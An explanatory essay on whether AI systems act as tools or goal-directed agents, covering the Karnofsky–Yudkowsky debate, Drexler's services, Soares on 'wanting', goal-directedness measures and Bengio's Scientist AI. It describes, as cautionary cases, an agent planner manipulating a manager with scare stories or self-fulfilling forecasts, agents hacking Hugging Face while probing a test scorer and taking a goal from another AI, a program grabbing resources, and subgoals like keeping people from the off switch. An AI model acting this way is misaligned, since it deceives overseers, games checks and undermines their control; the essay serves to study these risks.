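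Engineers can reward progress without also rewarding the robot for standing still. A method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999 rewards changes in position instead of position. The robot would get 16.8 points for reaching the doorway, nothing for staying there, another 2.1 for handing over the parcel, and −18.9 for going back to waiting, so the bonuses add up to zero over a round trip. But to use this method, engineers must know which part of the score is a bonus, and a reward function learned from people's choices doesn't separate the bonus from the rest.

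### When a means becomes an end

To test whether the warehouse robot prefers a clear aisle for its own sake, the engineers could tell it that parcels are now worthless, and check that it has registered this and has no other use for the aisle. If it then stops clearing the aisle, its ranking came from a preference for delivered parcels.

If the robot carries on, a second robot clears the aisle before it arrives. A robot running on habit or a typed-in list may still drive over and repeat the clearing motions, because its ranking is left over from an earlier reward or instruction. A robot that wants the aisle clear will do something else. It will also look for another way in if its usual route is blocked, and give up some battery charge to get there. A robot that does these things has come to prefer a clear aisle for its own sake.

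A ranking can be a preference of the system even if it began as a means. Evolution probably gave people a desire to play because play helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but children want to play for its own sake. The same is true of the robot in the doorway, if it uses its learned reward to work out how to get there. Its users valued the doorway only as a step towards a delivery, but the robot would keep standing there even if no customers were left.

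## Tools and agents

The robot in the doorway causes trouble because it acts on its learned ranking. If it only displayed the ranking, a warehouse manager could see the mistake and tell it to hand over the parcel. Researchers have argued since at least 2011 about whether powerful AI systems could likewise compare plans but leave people to act on them.

### A planner that only displays its plan

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for such systems in a critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it.

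Karnofsky generalised this into two kinds of program. Both first use their data to calculate which action would maximise some measure, such as parcels delivered. A tool then displays that action with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what happens next, so they can choose to build the tool. Karnofsky thought it a "category error" to describe a tool as wanting something, and saw no reason to expect one to deceive anyone.

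The tool and the agent compare outcomes in the same way. If a warehouse planner calculates that charging first leads to six deliveries and clearing first leads to four, the calculation is the same whether the result drives a motor or appears on a screen. Under the comparison reading, the tool lacks only the final step, in which the comparison guides what the system does. A manager who approves every plan supplies that step, so the manager and the tool together behave much like the agent. This arrangement is safer than the agent only to the extent that the manager notices bad plans.

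In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that real planners can't check every route. A common shortcut, weighted A* search, guarantees only that the route's travel time is within a known factor of the shortest possible. If that factor is 1.5 and the quickest route takes 20 minutes, the planner may display one that takes 30. Its recommendation therefore depends on its search method as well as its goal. A planner for much harder problems, such as curing a disease, would recommend whatever good plans its methods made easy to find.

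Displaying a plan is also difficult. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A general planner needs a rule for selecting a few facts to show people, and Yudkowsky expected the obvious rules to go wrong. For example, a warehouse planner might score its messages by how accurate the manager's expectations prove to be. It could then report that the aisle will stay blocked all day, which would lead the manager to send the clearing crew home and make the forecast come true.

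Drexler (2019) draws a distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* that helps with part of this problem. A planner can score a plan by its results if people follow it, or by the results of recommending it. Suppose plan A would deliver ten parcels and plan B eight, but the manager would follow A only half the time and B nine times in ten, and nothing is delivered if the manager doesn't follow the recommended plan. If the planner assumes that the manager will follow the plan, A wins by 10 to 8. If it scores the recommendation, B wins by 7.2 to 5, but recommending A with a scare story that made the manager always follow it would score 10. Only a planner that scores its recommendations can raise its score by manipulating the manager. Drexler warns, though, that competition may favour systems whose messages are misleadingly attractive.

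So removing the motors still leaves the problem of choosing what to score. Yudkowsky agreed that sending plans through a human might have some value, but said he had made little progress in stating precisely what it achieves.

### The pressure to let tools act

Karnofsky thought that nearly all software works as a tool or could easily do so. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human input, because that input would usually not help enough to justify getting it.

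The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen developed this into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If half the time spent on each trading decision goes to a person checking the program's work, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. More generally, if people account for a share h of the time, speeding up everything else can't make the process more than 1/h times as fast. As programs get faster, the human becomes the main source of delay.

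Human involvement can also reduce accuracy. In chess contests where people and programs played as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because a person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

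A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of every available resource, including the AI. A warehouse planning tool could put "connect the planner directly to the robots" at the top of its list just because that plan delivers the most parcels. The manager could refuse, but would have a good commercial reason to accept.

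Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, which part of a picture to examine and how long to work on a question. And an agent can match any tool by not acting, if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Choices like these are a form of arbitration, because a network that spends more computation on one corner of a picture is allocating a scarce resource among subtasks. But they don't require ranking outcomes in the world. A medical program might spend more computation on a shadow in a scan because this usually improves its diagnoses, without doing anything to influence what happens to the patient. Gwern makes a strong case that useful tools will do a lot of arbitration, and that markets will favour systems that act. But a system that chooses what to compute needs something more before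 it steers the world, such as training that rewards it for its effects on the world.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not developers want this. It adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agent-like because customers want agents.

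### Many bounded services

Drexler expects AI systems to automate most tasks, including AI research, but doesn't think this requires a single agent with broad goals. He describes a large collection of AI services instead. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

A translation program, for example, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, however intelligent the program is. Acquiring more computers would be wasted effort for a job that ends in a second. Drexler also expects strong optimisation to make such systems narrower. If engineers penalise a translation program for the computation it uses during development, they will tend to get one that plans only as much as translation requires, just as a competitive racing car has no room for passengers.

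Drexler argues that consistent preferences are not evidence of broad ambitions. He notes that a system meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if it never acts, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so can't contradict itself. A group of rational services also doesn't have to behave like one rational agent. One service can propose plans while another criticises them, and a customer can consult either separately.

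Arbitration between services then falls to customers, competition, or other services with bounded jobs. Drexler compares the result to the global economy, which acquires resources and improves its technology through many separate decisions, without an overall plan. He accepts that services could interact badly and that people could still build dangerous agents, such as a system trained by reinforcement learning with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts.

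Even when a customer asks for a bounded task, the system may be pursuing something else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test with an automated scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

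Drexler could reply that these agents weren't the kind of services he recommends. He suggests using fixed components that keep no memory between jobs and can't negotiate with one another, whereas these agents worked together. That is a fair defence of his design, but it also means that the safety comes from how engineers build the components and control their communication, not from giving an agent a short task.

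### A planner with somebody else's map

Shah, too, has used Google Maps to argue that a system can plan well without seeking resources. The app finds routes to people's destinations, and it doesn't try to acquire computers or money in the process.

A critic objected that Google Maps is a poor guide to more general systems because it works only within a model its programmers gave it. A system that built its own detailed model of the world would find that money and computing power help with almost any goal. The critic also thought it made little difference whether people or the machine carried out the plans. People who follow a plan they don't understand are in effect an extension of the machine, and people who do understand it could just as well let the machine carry it out.

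The objection shows that a more general planner could discover plans for gaining resources. Whether it would choose one also depends on which plans it can propose and how it scores them. Suppose a route planner learns everything about city government. If it can still propose only routes, it will never propose bribing an official to change the traffic lights. If it can propose anything the driver could do, and scores proposals only by arrival time, bribery might score highest.

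Restricting the proposals may not be enough when a system learns from results. Another participant in the debate imagined a chess program that shares a computer with other software. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may shut down some programs to free space. The chess program might learn to search so widely early on that the other programs are shut down, because it then has more memory and plays better. It would still choose only chess moves and have no representation of the other programs. Limiting its memory would prevent this, but somebody would have to think of setting the limit.

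### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares argued that a system's success at long tasks is nearly the same thing as its wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", a phrase from his essay's title. He makes no claim about what the system feels.

Soares assumes that anyone carrying out a long task in the real world will run into unplanned obstacles. He says a system can finish such tasks reliably only if it finds ways around the obstacles and keeps returning to the same target. Suppose a job has 50 stages, each with a 5 per cent chance of an obstacle. A robot that gives up at the first obstacle finishes the job 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent of the time, while one that gets around nine obstacles in ten finishes it 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78 per cent. A robot that took up a new target after each obstacle would also rarely finish the job.

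The remaining premise is Soares's definition of wanting, under which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, we wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. By this definition, a system that succeeds at long tasks in a messy world almost has to want something.

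The argument is weaker where people remove the obstacles. Machines in a car factory stop whenever a part is out of place, but the factory still completes a long and complicated task every day because workers keep the parts in place and restart the machines. Soares's conclusion applies to a system that has to work without help in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it.

Soares's argument needs a robot that takes up a subgoal, such as clearing a pallet from the aisle, because it helps with delivery, and drops it when it no longer helps. Choosing among subgoals is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A robot with a fixed list can choose between clearing the pallet, going around it and doing something else just by taking the next job on the list. A robot that never has more than one subgoal at a time has nothing to choose among, but it can still meet the requirement.

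Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the argument shifts between two meanings of "want". If an AI system wants something only in the sense that it finds good ways to reach whatever target its users give it, they can change what it wants by changing the target. Arguments about AI takeover depend on a system having wants that people can't control or test for.

This is a good objection to treating all wanting as dangerous, though a system might pursue a target so persistently that it treats an engineer at the off switch as another obstacle. Whether it does depends largely on the exact target. A robot that persistently pursued "deliver the parcels unless someone tells you to stop" would still want something in Soares's sense, but an order to stop would not be an obstacle to its target. Soares doubts that developers can currently give AI systems such precise targets.

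### Three measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to replace the labels "tool" and "agent" with something measurable. Comparing three robots shows how these measures differ. The first robot works through a typed list of jobs in order. The second has a selector that its engineers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. The third is a planner that predicts the results of its options and can invent subgoals, such as fetching a trolley.

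Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then after observing behaviour b,

P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) / (P(b | agent) + P(b | device)).

Suppose an observer considers 50 goals and 50 simple rules, and watches a robot choose among three jobs in each of ten unfamiliar buildings. If one of the goals predicts all ten choices, the agent description gives those choices a probability of about 1/50. If none of the rules fits and the observer can only guess, the device description gives them a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1/59,000. The probability that the robot is an agent is then more than 99.9 per cent. This result depends on which descriptions the observer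 considers, as does Fernandez's proposal about the shortest program.

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. In a similar experiment described by Levine, someone connects a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, and the thermostat then makes the room colder whenever it gets too cold. Engineers could test the warehouse robots by switching two conveyor belts, so that parcels left in bay A return to storage and only those left in bay B reach customers.

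Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better someone can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing. They imagine an agent that picks action a in state s with a probability π(a | s) proportional to exp(β × U(s, a)), where U measures how much each action helps with the goal, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. For a single choice among n actions, the system's goal-directedness is the average of

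log₂ π(a | s) − log₂(1/n)

over its actual choices, using the value of β that makes this average highest. (For a series of decisions, U has to take later choices into account.)

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two jobs, and each time one of them is better for delivering parcels by the same margin. If the robot picks the better job 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting imaginary agent does too. The measure is then 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the robot always picked the better job and 0 if it did so half the time.

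| Robot | Orseau: agent or device, in unfamiliar buildings | Kenton: does it adapt to the switched belts? | MacDermott: goal-directedness towards parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed list | Almost certainly a device | No | 0 bits, if the list gives the better job half the time |
| Frozen selector | Depends on how well its training carries over | No, unless its engineers resume training | 0.53 bits, if it is right 90 per cent of the time |
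| Planner | Almost certainly an agent | Yes, once it learns about the switch | 1 bit, if it is always right |

The frozen selector is the hardest to classify. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time in a new building, its goal-directedness there falls to 0.03 bits, although nothing inside it has changed. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether it is an agent depends on whether the system includes the training process. By the same reasoning, the robot with the typed list would count as adapting if the system included the engineers who rewrite its list.

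MacDermott and colleagues' measure also needs a goal to measure against. The robot with the typed list scores the maximum if the goal is to follow the list, as Shah's construction would suggest, so the observer has to specify which outcomes matter. The observer also has to know the possible actions. The maximum is 3 bits with eight subgoals to choose from, instead of 1 bit with two, but nobody can list every subgoal available to a planner that invents its own.

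A planner that stops when people tell it to and one that resists can get identical results on all three measures if nobody tries to stop them during the test, so none of the three measures danger.

### Scientist AI

In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a capable system with as little goal-directedness as possible. One part would generate theories to explain what the system observes, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. The system would estimate probabilities and would not choose actions in the world.

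One use would be to check the plans of other AI systems. Suppose a warehouse planner's route takes a robot through a fire door. Three theories about the building have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and under them the chance of someone getting hurt is 1, 2 and 50 per cent respectively. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.2 per cent. A rule that blocks any plan with a risk above 5 per cent would stop the robot, but a checker that used only the most probable theory would let it through.

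An AI that only answers questions would still have to choose among subgoals. In an older essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Scientist AI would have to decide which theories to develop and how to use its computing time. But it could rank lines of thought by how much they improve its answers without ranking states of the world.

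The two kinds of ranking could become connected if the system could improve its score by changing the world. Levine illustrates the worry with an agent that only tries to avoid surprise, which it can do most easily by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by training the question-answering part against the system's own theories, so that it would gain nothing by changing the world. Their safety argument applies to the result of ideal training, which a real network would only approximate.

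Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic about finding a technical solution to the risks of advanced AI.

When a Scientist AI checks an agent's plans, there is still an agent. People could also make the Scientist AI part of an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to get the parcels delivered and carries out that action. The Scientist AI could answer every query honestly and without pursuing any goal, while the whole system kept steering towards getting the parcels delivered.

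### What to check in a design

A robot lawnmower that follows a fixed pattern acts all day without supervision but never compares outcomes. A program that only displays investment advice may compare outcomes decades ahead, so it needs more careful checking than the lawnmower, even though the label "agent" fits the lawnmower better.

Engineers should find out where outcomes are compared. If a programmer typed in the list of subgoals, the programmer made the comparison, so the robot can't come up with a dangerous new plan, but it also can't come up with one to handle an emergency. A frozen selector relies on comparisons made during training, which may be out of date. A planner compares outcomes while the robot works, so engineers need to know which plans it can propose and which results it takes into account.

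They should also ask how far ahead the planner compares outcomes. Suppose a robot that takes over a second charger would make three fewer deliveries today and one more on each later day. A planner that counts deliveries only until closing time would leave the charger alone. One that counts deliveries over seven days, including today, would take it, because the robot would lose three deliveries and gain six. The two planners may behave identically until a second charger becomes available.

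It also matters who can change the ranking and how easily. An engineer can rewrite a typed list in a minute, but a learned ranking may need retraining and can persist until then, as the rats' habits did. A planner that takes its goals from messages is easy to redirect, for outsiders as well as its owners. Levine notes that hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face incident took the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent rather than a human.

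The last check is whether the system can add subgoals. With a fixed set of six jobs, engineers can examine all 15 pairs before the robot starts work. A planner that creates its own subgoals may invent one that nobody has examined, such as keeping people away from the off switch. Engineers could require a manager's approval for new subgoals only, which would avoid much of the delay that Gwern expects from human checks. If a robot makes 1,000 choices and adds five subgoals a day, and each approval takes a minute, the manager would spend five minutes a day approving subgoals instead of almost 17 hours approving every choice. This works only if the robot can't pursue a new subgoal under the name of an old one.
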